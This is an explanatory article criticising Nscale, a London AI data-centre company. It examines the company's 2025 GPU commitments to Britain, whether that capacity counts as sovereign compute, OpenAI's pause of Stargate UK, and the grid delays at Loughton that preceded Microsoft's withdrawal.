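# Criticism of Nscale: sovereignty, delivery risk and energy

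## What Nscale is and what it promised Britain

Nscale is a London-based company that builds data centres and rents out the computer chips inside them to AI developers. It was founded in May 2024, and within sixteen months the British government had made it central to the country's AI plans. Its main British project is a data centre at Loughton in Essex. Nscale learned that the site would not have enough power until the 2030s, and in October 2026 Microsoft, the site's only publicly announced customer, withdrew, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Nscale remains committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026), but in early December it still had neither timely power nor a named customer there.

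### The business of renting out chips

Nscale is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company that rents out mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia, on which developers train and run AI models. Large cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out all kinds of computing. The best-known neocloud is the American firm CoreWeave. Nscale prefers to call itself a "hyperscaler", the usual term for the largest cloud firms, but its lobbyists in Washington registered it with the US Senate as a "Neocloud company".

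Building a data centre begins with land and electricity. GPUs draw so much power that developers measure data centres in megawatts (MW) rather than floor space. A site is of little use without a grid connection, which is the physical link and the right to draw a set amount of power from a set date. Nscale started in Norway, at a data centre in Glomfjord that reportedly runs on hydroelectricity. In January 2025 it announced that it had bought its first British site, at Loughton, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*.

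Nscale owns some of its data centres and rents space in other companies' facilities for the rest, an arrangement called colocation. In July 2024 it bought Kontena, a specialist in modular data centres.

Nscale then has to fill the building with GPUs, which it buys largely with borrowed money. It took out a $1.4 billion loan for GPU purchases in early 2026, according to Data Phoenix's *Nscale announces Europe's largest Series C*. In 2025, when Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker planned a joint data centre at Kvandal, Norway, they committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, or some $50 million per megawatt. According to Aker's stock exchange filing, carried by FinancialReports, the partners would contribute "upwards of" $250 million in equity, half from each. That left up to three quarters of the cost to come from elsewhere, presumably mostly from lenders.

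The last step is to rent out the capacity for years at a time. A customer's commitment to buy capacity is called offtake. It can be a firm contract or only an intention to look into one, and the difference matters to a lender because the rent repays the loan. A large site therefore usually needs an anchor tenant, a main customer whose contract makes the building worth financing. Microsoft would have been the anchor tenant at Loughton, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

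Years can pass between signing a customer and switching on the chips. In August 2026, Nscale had about 25,000 chips running and nearly 289,000 either active or under contract, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*.

Critics have faulted Nscale at every stage of this sequence. They point out that its sites lack power and that it has built less than it has announced. They doubt that it can raise the money its contracts require. In Britain, they also object that most of the capacity would have gone to American tenants.

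### From Bitcoin to AI

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency-mining company from Melbourne with sites in Ohio and Norway. Josh Payne, who had once worked in coal mining, founded Arkon with Nathan Townsend. Bitcoin mining and AI both need cheap electricity and buildings that can cool large numbers of machines. In December 2023 Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million. Its plans included tripling its American capacity to 300 MW and starting an AI cloud service from its existing data centre in Norway.

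Arkon then tried to get a listing in Amsterdam through a reverse merger with a shell company. Talks began in February 2024, but the two sides gave up that November. In the meantime, Arkon had spun out its AI business as Nscale, which was incorporated in Britain on 29 May 2024. Payne became its chief executive. In autumn 2025, Computer Weekly found seven Nscale directors listed in the British company register. Four lived in the United States, two in Britain and one in Australia. Payne was the only one of the seven listed as a person with "significant control".

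Nscale raised $155 million in December 2024. On 17 September 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that Nvidia had invested £500 million ($683 million) in the company, according to a CNBC article that Newsio republished. Eight days later Nscale (2025) announced a $1.1 billion round, which it called the largest of its type in European history. Aker led the round, and Nvidia, Dell and Nokia took part. Nscale did not say how much each investor contributed.

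Nscale raised another $2 billion in March 2026, in a round led again by Aker, this time with the American investment firm 8090 Industries. The round valued Nscale at $14.6 billion. Nscale (2026) noted at the foot of its announcement that the total included money from an earlier "SAFE", an agreement under which investors pay first and receive their shares later. Nvidia invested again, so it is both a shareholder in Nscale and the maker of the chips Nscale buys. At the same time, Aker transferred its half of the Norwegian joint venture to Nscale. An Aker subsidiary held 22.68% of Nscale by July, according to the registration that Nscale's lobbyists filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2026).

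Three well-known directors joined the board along with the money: Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta; Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo. They sit with Payne, Aker's chief executive Øyvind Eriksen, Rael Nurick and Jacob Leschly. Clegg held more than 900,000 shares by September 2026, according to The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026), which described the company as "relatively untested". By then Nscale had filed to list in New York. It has since postponed the listing until 2027, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported on 4 December.

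### The package of September 2025

Nscale made its first large promise to Britain in January 2025, when it pledged $2.5 billion for British data centres over three years. On the same day, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out 50 measures to speed up the building and use of AI. Nscale had also signed a contract to build a data centre at Loughton by 2026, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025).

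Nscale made its best-known promise on 16 September 2025, on the eve of President Trump's state visit. Britain and the United States had agreed a Tech Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and American technology firms announced investments in Britain worth £31 billion. Nscale's contribution was an "overall commitment of up to 58,640" Nvidia GPUs. The announcement by Nscale (2025) had three parts, each worded differently.

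Nscale and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" for a site at Loughton that would offer 50 MW of AI capacity, scalable to 90 MW. It would at first house 23,040 GPUs, with delivery in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft would use them to provide its Azure cloud service to customers across Britain. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) describes the arrangement as a lease of computing capacity.

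The second part was Stargate UK, a partnership of Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It would run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain for uses where it matters which country's law applies, such as public services, finance and national security. The wording was looser than for the first part, with OpenAI to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and "the potential to scale" to 31,000 over time. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) has almost the same words. The partners expected to spread the project over several sites, including Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle that already had data centres.

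Nscale would also deploy 4,600 GPUs with DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service, partly for an online marketplace serving AI developers. The company named no customer for these chips.

| Part of the package | GPUs | Wording | Standing in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, for Microsoft | 23,040 | "entered a commitment" | Commitment between Nscale and Microsoft |
| Stargate UK, first phase | up to 8,000 | OpenAI "will explore offtake" | Possibility, for early 2026 |
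| Stargate UK, expansion | up to 23,000 more | "potential to scale" | Possibility, with no date |
| DGX Cloud | 4,600 | Nscale "will deploy" | Nscale's stated plan, with no named customer |
| Total | up to 58,640 | | |

The advertised figure is the sum of 23,040, 31,000 and 4,600 chips, with Stargate UK counted at its largest possible size. OpenAI's possible share is about 53% of the total, and the chips Microsoft had committed to are about 39%. If Stargate UK had stopped after its first phase, the total would have been 35,640.

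The partners' announcements that day gave slightly different numbers. NVIDIA (2025) rounded the British total to 60,000 GPUs, sometimes adding "up to", and gave Loughton "more than 24,000". Microsoft put the Loughton figure at more than 23,000 and counted the machine as part of its own $30 billion British investment, describing it as a supercomputer it would build "in partnership with Nscale". Nvidia also said that Nscale, CoreWeave and others would install up to 120,000 Nvidia GPUs in Britain at a cost of up to £11 billion, so about half of the planned chips would be Nscale's. Britain was the smaller part of Nscale's business, since the company was planning 300,000 GPUs worldwide.

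### How ministers described the company

The government began praising Nscale well before the September package. In January 2025 it called the company "one of the UK's leading AI companies", and two days later "one of our leading home-grown success stories". Nscale was then less than eight months old and, as Computer Weekly pointed out, had not yet had to file accounts. The magazine also questioned "home-grown", because the company had Australian origins and most of what it had built was in Norway.

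In September the standard phrase became "British firm Nscale". The UK government used it in its main announcement of the American deal, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, which promised that British businesses would gain access to the chips "they need to adopt AI, innovate and compete". Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spoke of "harnessing homegrown talent and building sovereign capability" in a quotation for Nscale's press release. When the company announced its $1.1 billion funding round nine days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised "UK-founded companies like Nscale".

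People often call Nscale a "national champion", a phrase with two sources. The Action Plan had called for "companies at the frontier that will be our UK national champions", without naming any. Huang, whose company had just bought its stake in Nscale, applied the label, telling reporters in London that Nscale "could be a national champion for AI infrastructure in the UK", as Data Centre Magazine's *Where does Jensen Huang see Nvidia in UK Data Centre Future?* reported. Payne used a version of another Action Plan slogan, that Britain must be an AI maker and not just an AI taker, in both the government's press release and his own.

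The government described OpenAI's commitment in firmer terms than the companies had. OpenAI had undertaken to explore offtake, but the UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, published the same day, said the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs". A week later, in the UK government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*, officials wrote that phase one would see up to 8,000 GPUs "deployed early next year". Both announcements kept the words "up to" but omitted the qualification that OpenAI would explore offtake.

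The word "sovereign" also recurs in these announcements. In its broadest sense, sovereign compute is computing capacity that a state can control or direct to its own priorities, though how much control the term requires is disputed. Nscale had described itself as Britain's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider". In January 2025 the government called Loughton "the largest UK sovereign AI data centre". By September Microsoft was the customer, and Nscale and the government instead described Loughton as the country's largest AI supercomputer. They reserved "sovereign" for Stargate UK, the part of the package meant to run OpenAI's models.

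## Does computing power rented to American firms count as sovereign?

None of the capacity that Nscale promised Britain in September 2025 was sovereign by the government's definition. A British-registered company would have run the machines in Britain, but American firms would have controlled access to almost all of them. Nscale and its partners use "sovereign" more loosely, and they have a serious argument that Britain gains from such capacity whatever it is called.

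### The government's definition

The definition of sovereign compute comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at ministers' request. The plan divides the computing capacity that Britain will need into three kinds. Sovereign compute is "owned and/or allocated by the public sector". Domestic compute is in Britain but "privately owned and operated". International compute belongs to partner countries, and Britain gets access to it by agreement.

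Sovereign compute lets the state quickly direct computing capacity to its own priorities. Clifford's examples were research missions, academics and start-ups that want to train models, and critical services during a market disruption. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest of the three kinds.

The words "and/or allocated" mean that Loughton could have qualified as sovereign without state ownership, if the state had reserved some of the chips and chosen who used them. Neither Nscale's announcement nor OpenAI's mentions any state right to do this, so Loughton and Stargate UK both count as domestic compute.

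The government's own documents distinguished publicly funded sovereign compute from private data centres. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes public spending on sovereign compute as a complement to more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres. A year later, the government's progress report on the plan listed the state's own contributions as free computing for researchers and start-ups through the AI Research Resource, and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British AI companies. The government did not follow this distinction when it called Loughton "sovereign" in the same month as Clifford's plan.

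Companies often use "sovereign" more broadly. TechRadar's *The AI opportunity action plan* lists three approaches to sovereign AI, one of which has government working with industry. Nscale has used the term more broadly still. When Nscale (2025) announced about 12,600 GPUs for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal, it promised European customers "sovereign AI solutions within the EU". In that deal a British company was supplying an American one in Portugal, so the service seems to have been sovereign only in its location.

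### Six tests of control

A country can control where its computers are without controlling who owns them or what runs on them. The table applies six tests to Loughton, as Nscale planned it with Microsoft, and to Stargate UK.

| Test | Loughton | Stargate UK |
|---|---|---|
| Do the machines stand in Britain? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the operator British? | Partly: British-registered, with large foreign shareholders | Partly, for the same reason |
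| Are the chips British? | No: Nvidia | No: Nvidia, with some designs from Arm |
| Are the models British? | Depends on what Azure customers choose to run | No: OpenAI |
| Is the data beyond the reach of foreign law? | No | No |
| Can the British state put its own users first? | No announced right | No announced right |

Location is the only test that both projects would clearly have passed. The result on ownership is mixed, because Nscale and its chief executive are based in Britain but much of the company's money is foreign. Aker paid $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), and has since become the largest shareholder.

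Katie Prescott, the technology business editor of The Times, focused her criticism on ownership. In *We need overseas AI expertise — but must manage the risks too* (2025), she wrote that Nscale "puts a British face on the billions of foreign capital" that the country needs to reach its computing targets. She thought companies like Nscale were calming a fear that an unfriendly United States might switch off Britain's digital infrastructure. She considered American firms impossible to replicate and did not want Britain to do without them, but she objected that data centres on British soil do little about a dependence that the government had called "a chronic strategic risk" in July 2025.

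RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, raised a similar doubt about the September deals in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, asking how sovereign the infrastructure can be when American companies fund, design, build and run it. That description only partly fits Nscale, which was to build and operate its sites itself, but it fits the chips and customers much better.

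The chip test is the least useful for judging Nscale, since almost any large AI data centre in Europe would fail it. However, OpenAI pointed out that Arm, a British company, supplies designs used in Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The models matter more than the chips, because Stargate UK was meant to run OpenAI's models, and a developer can withdraw a model wherever the chips are.

In June 2026, a US export order banned foreign nationals from using models made by Anthropic, an American developer. Anthropic withdrew the models completely, including from the major cloud services, and British companies that had started building on them lost access overnight, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, Lawfare later reported. Chips in Britain would not have protected those companies, because the order restricted who could use the models, regardless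 of where they ran. A similar order against OpenAI could have left Stargate UK without the models it was supposed to run.

The CLOUD Act, a US statute of 2018, also lets American authorities use a warrant or similar order to demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction holds or controls, even on servers abroad. Microsoft and OpenAI are American, so moving their servers to Essex or Tyneside would not by itself protect customers' data from these demands. Encryption helps if the customer alone holds the keys, but an AI service normally has to decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption protects requests less than it protects stored files. Nscale is a British company, so its own exposure is less certain, but its American business could give US courts a basis for jurisdiction.

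### Who would have controlled the chips

Nscale's package did worst on the last test in the table, who decides which users come first, which is also the test closest to the government's definition. Up to 54,040 of the 58,640 promised GPUs, or 92%, were for Microsoft or OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped after its first 8,000 GPUs, the two firms would still have had 87% of the smaller total. The other 4,600 GPUs would have reached British developers at least partly through Nvidia, which is also an American company.

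These percentages measure control, so the users could still have been British. Payne said the package would make computing available to "UK start-ups, scale-ups and enterprises". But those businesses would have bought it on terms set by Microsoft or OpenAI, which would also have decided whose work ran first in a shortage, subject to their contracts.

Weak British demand may be part of the problem. ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, found that Britain was expanding AI research and infrastructure without building a domestic base of customers. Public bodies were meanwhile buying AI services from foreign providers, which deepened the dependence that a sovereign strategy should reduce. This criticism was of national policy, not Nscale, but it helps explain why a British data centre company would look to American tenants. After the September deals, Turobov (2025), also writing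 from Cambridge, warned in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* against relying too heavily on a few US firms.

Nick Clegg, who now sits on Nscale's board, was one of the harshest critics of those deals. In September 2025 he called the transatlantic agreement "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley", according to The Guardian's *Nick Clegg* (2025). He also called the deals "mutton dressed as lamb", according to UKTN's *Nick Clegg slams recent US-UK tech trade deals* (2025), and said that Britain risked becoming "a kind of vassal state, technologically", according to The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?*. He was criticising the whole set of investments, including the money Microsoft intended for Loughton.

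Clegg joined Nscale six months later. He has since told City AM that the British debate about AI sovereignty is "slightly dishonest", because the country has only "marginal relevance" in the technology. He also said in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* that no one in their right mind would train a large language model in Britain. Clegg thought Britain was weak and dependent both times, but in 2025 he was attacking deals he thought would deepen that dependence, and he now helps to oversee a company that took part in them.

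Parliament has considered the general question without singling out Nscale. In June 2026 MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make the government publish a strategy assessing the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026). In November, Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026) reported that a House of Lords committee had since opened an inquiry into whether Britain can build enough computing infrastructure for its AI ambitions.

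### OpenAI steps back in Britain and Norway

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It had planned to explore renting its first chips there in the first quarter of that year. OpenAI said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the company was also cutting back ambitious spending plans before a stock market listing.

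OpenAI's concern about regulation was copyright in particular, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The government had first intended to let developers train AI on copyrighted works, but after a backlash from musicians and other artists it took a holding position in late March that did not allow open access. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since other European countries had similar copyright problems. He found energy costs and overstretched investment plans more believable explanations. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, accepted that both of OpenAI's concerns were real but doubted that they fully explained the pause. He suspected that the company was limiting its risks before the listing, and perhaps pressing ministers for clearer support.

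The copyright explanation is also a poor fit for the project. Copyright rules on training affect how developers make a model, but OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a way to run existing models on British chips. Energy is a better explanation, because a data centre's operator pays for electricity whether the site is used to train models or run them. In any case, OpenAI had little to cancel. When it announced the pause, nobody had applied for planning permission for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named, and no construction was under way. OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum with the government was explicitly non-binding.

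A week later OpenAI's role in Norway shrank as well. In July 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and Aker had announced Stargate Norway, a campus near Narvik with an initial 230 MW and a planned 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI had described itself as the site's "initial offtaker" and wanted roughly half the capacity, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026), but OpenAI never agreed terms with Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment to the site.

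OpenAI says it is going ahead in Norway, but as a Microsoft customer that plans to use the capacity through its existing $250 billion Azure contract. The Stargate Norway name seems to have disappeared, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Nscale filled the space, but the arrangement made it more dependent on Microsoft, one of the two customers that supply most of its revenue.

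American firms have also sought Nscale's capacity at other sites. Capelouto (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that both companies discussed renting capacity at Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia before Anthropic took the first building for $45 billion. In Britain, Google has reportedly agreed to use Nscale's chips at a site in West London. ITPro described this as the capacity OpenAI had given up, but Oladimeji (2026) says in *Google Secures Capacity at Nscale Facility in West London* that the site is separate from those planned for OpenAI.

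Nscale can apparently replace one American tenant with another if a site has power and the price is right. Britain is in a weaker position because it loses the capacity when a tenant leaves Essex, even if that tenant stays with Nscale by renting in Norway or Texas. When Microsoft left Loughton in October 2026, Nscale stressed that the two companies were still working together overseas. By then Nscale had lost one of the two customers behind 92% of its British package and had never secured the other.

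### The case for foreign tenants

OpenAI's main argument for Stargate UK was that local computing is important "where jurisdiction matters". A bank or government department may be unable to send sensitive data abroad. If the best model for its work is American, running that model in Britain may be the only way to use it. British regulators could also inspect the site and impose security duties on its operator. The risk from the CLOUD Act or an export order would remain, but the user would have more control than it would over a data centre in Virginia.

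Nscale bases its claim to sovereignty on being a "full-stack" provider, one that supplies the power, data centre, chips and cloud software together. Karl Havard, its chief commercial officer, said in July 2025 that local control over this infrastructure was essential to "national resilience, economic growth, and global competitiveness", Verdict reported. The claim has some force by comparison with rivals, since Nscale is at least based in Britain. Prescott cited an estimate that foreign companies own as much as 80% of British data centre capacity, and noted that Equinix, an American company, also calls a project in Hertfordshire "sovereign". But Nscale does not make the chips or the leading models, and at Loughton Microsoft would have put its own cloud service between Nscale and the users.

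A stronger defence is that foreign tenants help pay for infrastructure in Britain. Nscale pledged £2 billion for Loughton alone, four times the maximum the government has set aside for its Sovereign AI Unit. An anchor tenant like Microsoft can pay for a building that British customers could not yet fill, and the building, its power supply and its skilled staff stay in the country. Clifford made a similar argument in the Action Plan, calling private and international capital "critical" for domestic compute. On this view, critics are comparing Nscale's capacity with a publicly controlled alternative that nobody was offering to fund. But the argument depends on the tenants staying, and neither of the two large tenants in Britain stayed.

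Nscale's partnership with BT, the British telecoms company, comes closer to what critics have asked for. Two weeks after OpenAI's pause, Nscale (2026) announced plans for up to 14 MW of data centres at three existing BT sites. BT would supply the infrastructure and connections, and sell AI services to British companies and public bodies that want to keep their data and operations in the country. The chips would still be Nvidia's, but a British company would deal with the customers. The Next Web's *BT, Nscale, and Nvidia announce UK sovereign AI partnership* reported that BT and Nscale did not say where the sites are, and called 14 MW relatively modest for a large cloud provider.

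The BT plan's 14 MW is 28% of the 50 MW that Nscale planned for Loughton, and 16% of the 90 MW it hoped to reach there. At Loughton's ratio of chips to power, 14 MW would support about 6,450 GPUs, compared with the 23,040 intended for Microsoft. Under Clifford's definition, even this capacity would count as domestic rather than sovereign unless a public body reserved part of it and decided who could use it.

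## Planning, grid power and construction: what has been built

The Loughton site has had outline permission for a data centre since 2024, but in the spring of 2026 it was still a scaffolding yard. Nscale has made more progress abroad, where it has chips running and has raised money for new buildings, though its flagship Norwegian site is also late.

### Loughton, from permission to Microsoft's exit

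| Date | What happened | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The site gets outline permission | None given |
| January 2025 | Nscale announces that it has bought the site | 2026 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft commits to the site | First quarter of 2027 |
| March 2026 | The town council objects to a larger design | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| July 2026 | News breaks that the grid connection will be late | After the planned 2027 date |
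| October 2026 | Microsoft leaves | 2030s, if the site waits for the grid |

Outline permission settles whether a developer can build on a site and leaves some details for later approval. The Loughton application had already covered the building's access, layout and scale. When Nscale then wanted a bigger building, it asked Epping Forest District Council, the local planning authority, to vary the existing permission instead of making a new application.

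Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee 16 March 2026* (2026) lists the changes as an 8% larger footprint, 50% more height, 55% more volume and 50% more capacity. The committee objected and said that Nscale should submit a full new application. It also wanted "clear, independently verified evidence" that the data centre would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs, and firm commitments on renewable energy. Its other concerns were water for cooling, wildlife, noise and light.

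The town council could only advise, because the decision belonged to the district council. Its question about the grid proved justified four months later, when it emerged that the grid could not supply the site on time. The shortage first affected Nscale and its customer rather than the neighbours.

After the objection, Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* pointed out that a scaffolding business was still using the site. The article called the original target of late 2026 "always ambitious", partly because Britain is short of construction workers, and suggested planning as a possible cause of delay. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* still listed Loughton as due in the last quarter of 2026, although Nscale had promised Microsoft its chips for early 2027.

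Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, reportedly wrote to the council to express the government's strong support for the project, according to BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign*. The article attributed the delay to a redesign for more powerful computing systems, which fits the larger building the town council described.

When the town council's committee met again on 20 July, it told residents that the district council had already approved the larger design. Nscale still needed approval for some details, including archaeology and security. Thirty-four members of the public attended, up from two in March. Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee 20 July 2026* (2026) records a petition against the data centre with more than 2,000 signatures, and support for the campaign from the local MP, Neil Hudson.

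By then planning was no longer the main obstacle. On 13 July, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the site's 90 MW grid connection would not be ready for the planned 2027 opening. In early October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the delay would last for years. Two weeks later the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. According to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre weeks before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), the authorities had told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s.

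Many headlines gave the power shortage as the reason for Microsoft's exit. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) blamed "power supply concerns", and *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) gave much the same reason. But the Telegraph, which broke the story, did not say why Microsoft had left. According to EconoTimes, Reuters gave no reason either and said Microsoft had declined to comment.

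Power is still the most likely explanation. Microsoft had expected chips in early 2027 at a site that might not have enough power until the 2030s, and it was still renting capacity from Nscale elsewhere. Microsoft could also have had doubts about the price, or about how much capacity it needed in Britain.

Nscale replied it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power and other British locations. A spokesman told the Telegraph that the relationship with Microsoft "remains strong and long-term". He blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", which he said had no effect on Nscale's other contracts.

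### Why a funded project can wait years for power

A developer that needs a large electricity supply applies to the network company. The network company works out what the local grid can carry and offers a connection date, which can be years away if it must first build new lines, transformers or substations.

Network companies have traditionally handled applications in the order they arrived, and they have to plan as if the projects in the queue will go ahead. A speculative project with no tenant or money can therefore hold capacity that a funded project behind it needs. Some developers also apply for several sites when they intend to build on only one, which makes demand look higher than it is.

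Contracted demand in the queue for grid connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. Data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of the later figure. Peak demand for the whole of Britain is about 45 GW, so developers will probably never build many of these projects.

Ofgem has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt to discourage speculative applications. For a 90 MW site like Loughton, the fee would be about £21 million to £64 million, or roughly 1% to 3% of the project's £2 billion cost. A developer with a tenant and willing lenders could probably afford to tie up that much money. A speculator holding places for ten such sites would need about £210 million to £640 million, and might well give some of them up.

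The fee would help a project like Loughton only if speculative applications were delaying it. Removing those applications would free the capacity the network company has reserved for them, but it would not provide a substation that still has to be built. Nscale's "London-wide grid issue" could refer to either problem.

Other developers face delays too. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reported that some British projects face waits of close to a decade, and treated the delay as Britain's problem more than Nscale's. Sightline Climate, a research provider, found that 26% of data centre capacity was delayed in 2025, Pratty reported. Sightline expected power constraints, equipment shortages or local opposition to delay between 30% and 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026.

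These figures make the Loughton delay look fairly ordinary. They also mean the risk was well known in the industry while Nscale was announcing its dates.

### Gas instead of the grid

Nscale has held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose solid oxide fuel cells can make electricity from natural gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. With enough of these cells on site, the Loughton data centre could open before it gets its full grid connection.

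A fuel cell turns the gas into electricity through a high-temperature chemical reaction, without burning it. It emits very little of the nitrogen oxide that gas engines and turbines produce. This could matter at Loughton, which is beside Epping Forest, a protected habitat. In March, Loughton Town Council endorsed an objection to a different development. The objection said the forest was already suffering "chronic exceedance" of its critical levels for nitrogen.

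Fuel cells running on natural gas release roughly a third of a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If Loughton's first 50 MW ran on them all year, they would emit about 150,000 tonnes. The town council had asked for firm commitments on renewable energy and decarbonisation, and a gas supply would make those commitments harder to give.

The same conflict exists nationally. The Next Web reported that more than 100 British projects are considering gas while they wait for grid connections, although the government is trying to make the country's electricity cleaner. One forecaster expects clean sources to provide about 83% of Britain's electricity in 2030, against a target of 95%.

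Nscale plans to use on-site gas on a much larger scale in West Virginia. It has bought the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in Mason County with its own microgrid, a local power system that can run separately from the public network. In an announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, Nscale said it expects the first 2 GW to be online by the first half of 2028 and that the site could eventually have more than 8 GW. The first stage would have 40 times the 50 MW planned for Loughton's opening.

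Monarch is also to house the capacity Anthropic has ordered. Microsoft plans to take chips there in stages from late 2027, according to a separate Nscale announcement carried by AAP, but Dina describes its agreement as a letter of intent.

The emissions would be much higher than Loughton's. Gas-fired power typically releases at least 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 2 GW running continuously would emit about 7 million tonnes a year. The actual figure would depend on the equipment and how heavily Nscale uses it.

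Nscale doesn't depend on a network company's timetable if it generates its own electricity, but it must then deliver a power station as well as a data centre. It needs generating equipment, a gas supply and permits, and a delay to any of them can delay the use of the chips. In December 2026 Nscale had at most 19 months left to bring the first 2 GW online.

### Norway, Portugal and Texas

Nscale's flagship site in Norway gives some idea of how well the company keeps to a timetable when London's grid is not involved. Dina, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the site was six months behind schedule in October 2026, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW data centre running. Nscale has more experience in Norway than in any other country.

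Nscale has much larger plans at Narvik, where Computer Weekly listed another 290 MW to follow the first 230 MW. In August 2026 Nscale arranged $790 million of secured lending for a 108 MW data centre there, according to *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale. Goldman Sachs structured the loan, and the Nordic banks DNB and Nordea helped arrange it.

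This is good evidence that serious lenders expect Nscale to finish the building, but it does little to support the original timetable. At the campus's planned ratio of chips to power, 108 MW would support about 47,000 of the 100,000 GPUs due by the end of 2026. Nscale was still raising money to develop the building four months before that deadline.

In Portugal, Nscale had less to build because it is putting its chips in Start Campus's data centre at Sines. Microsoft's GPUs there were due from the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's Texas order was about eight times as large. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) reported that Nscale would deploy around 104,000 GPUs at a site of up to 240 MW, opening in the third quarter of 2026. Nscale leases that site from Ionic Digital and hopes to expand it to 1.2 GW. Computer Weekly later gave the Texas date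 as the third quarter of 2027, which could be a year's delay or a mistake.

Nscale had about 25,000 chips running worldwide in August 2026. That total could include the whole Portuguese order, but at least three quarters of the order for Texas, Nscale's largest project for 2026, must still have been outstanding. Texas was not necessarily late, since deliveries were only due to begin that quarter.

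Nscale has since made some progress. In November 2026 it switched on its first servers with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's latest generation, so it can evidently obtain and run new hardware. It is less clear whether it can do so in the quantities it has promised. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* acknowledged the company's rapid growth but described the unbuilt sites as a weakness in its case to investors.

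Nscale is right that a grid problem around London does not stop it from serving customers in Norway or Texas, but those customers are relying on it to finish much larger projects than the 30 MW data centre that was running late in October.

### Which delays were Nscale's own

Nscale controlled the design of its building, the timing of its planning applications and the dates it announced, but it could not make the network company build faster or control how many other projects joined the queue.

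The application for a larger building came before the town council along with separate applications to approve the scheme's remaining details, 14 months after Nscale first promised the Loughton site for 2026. Nscale may have spent part of that time adapting the design to newer chips, which would have been reasonable. But the redesign also used up most of the time the company had given itself.

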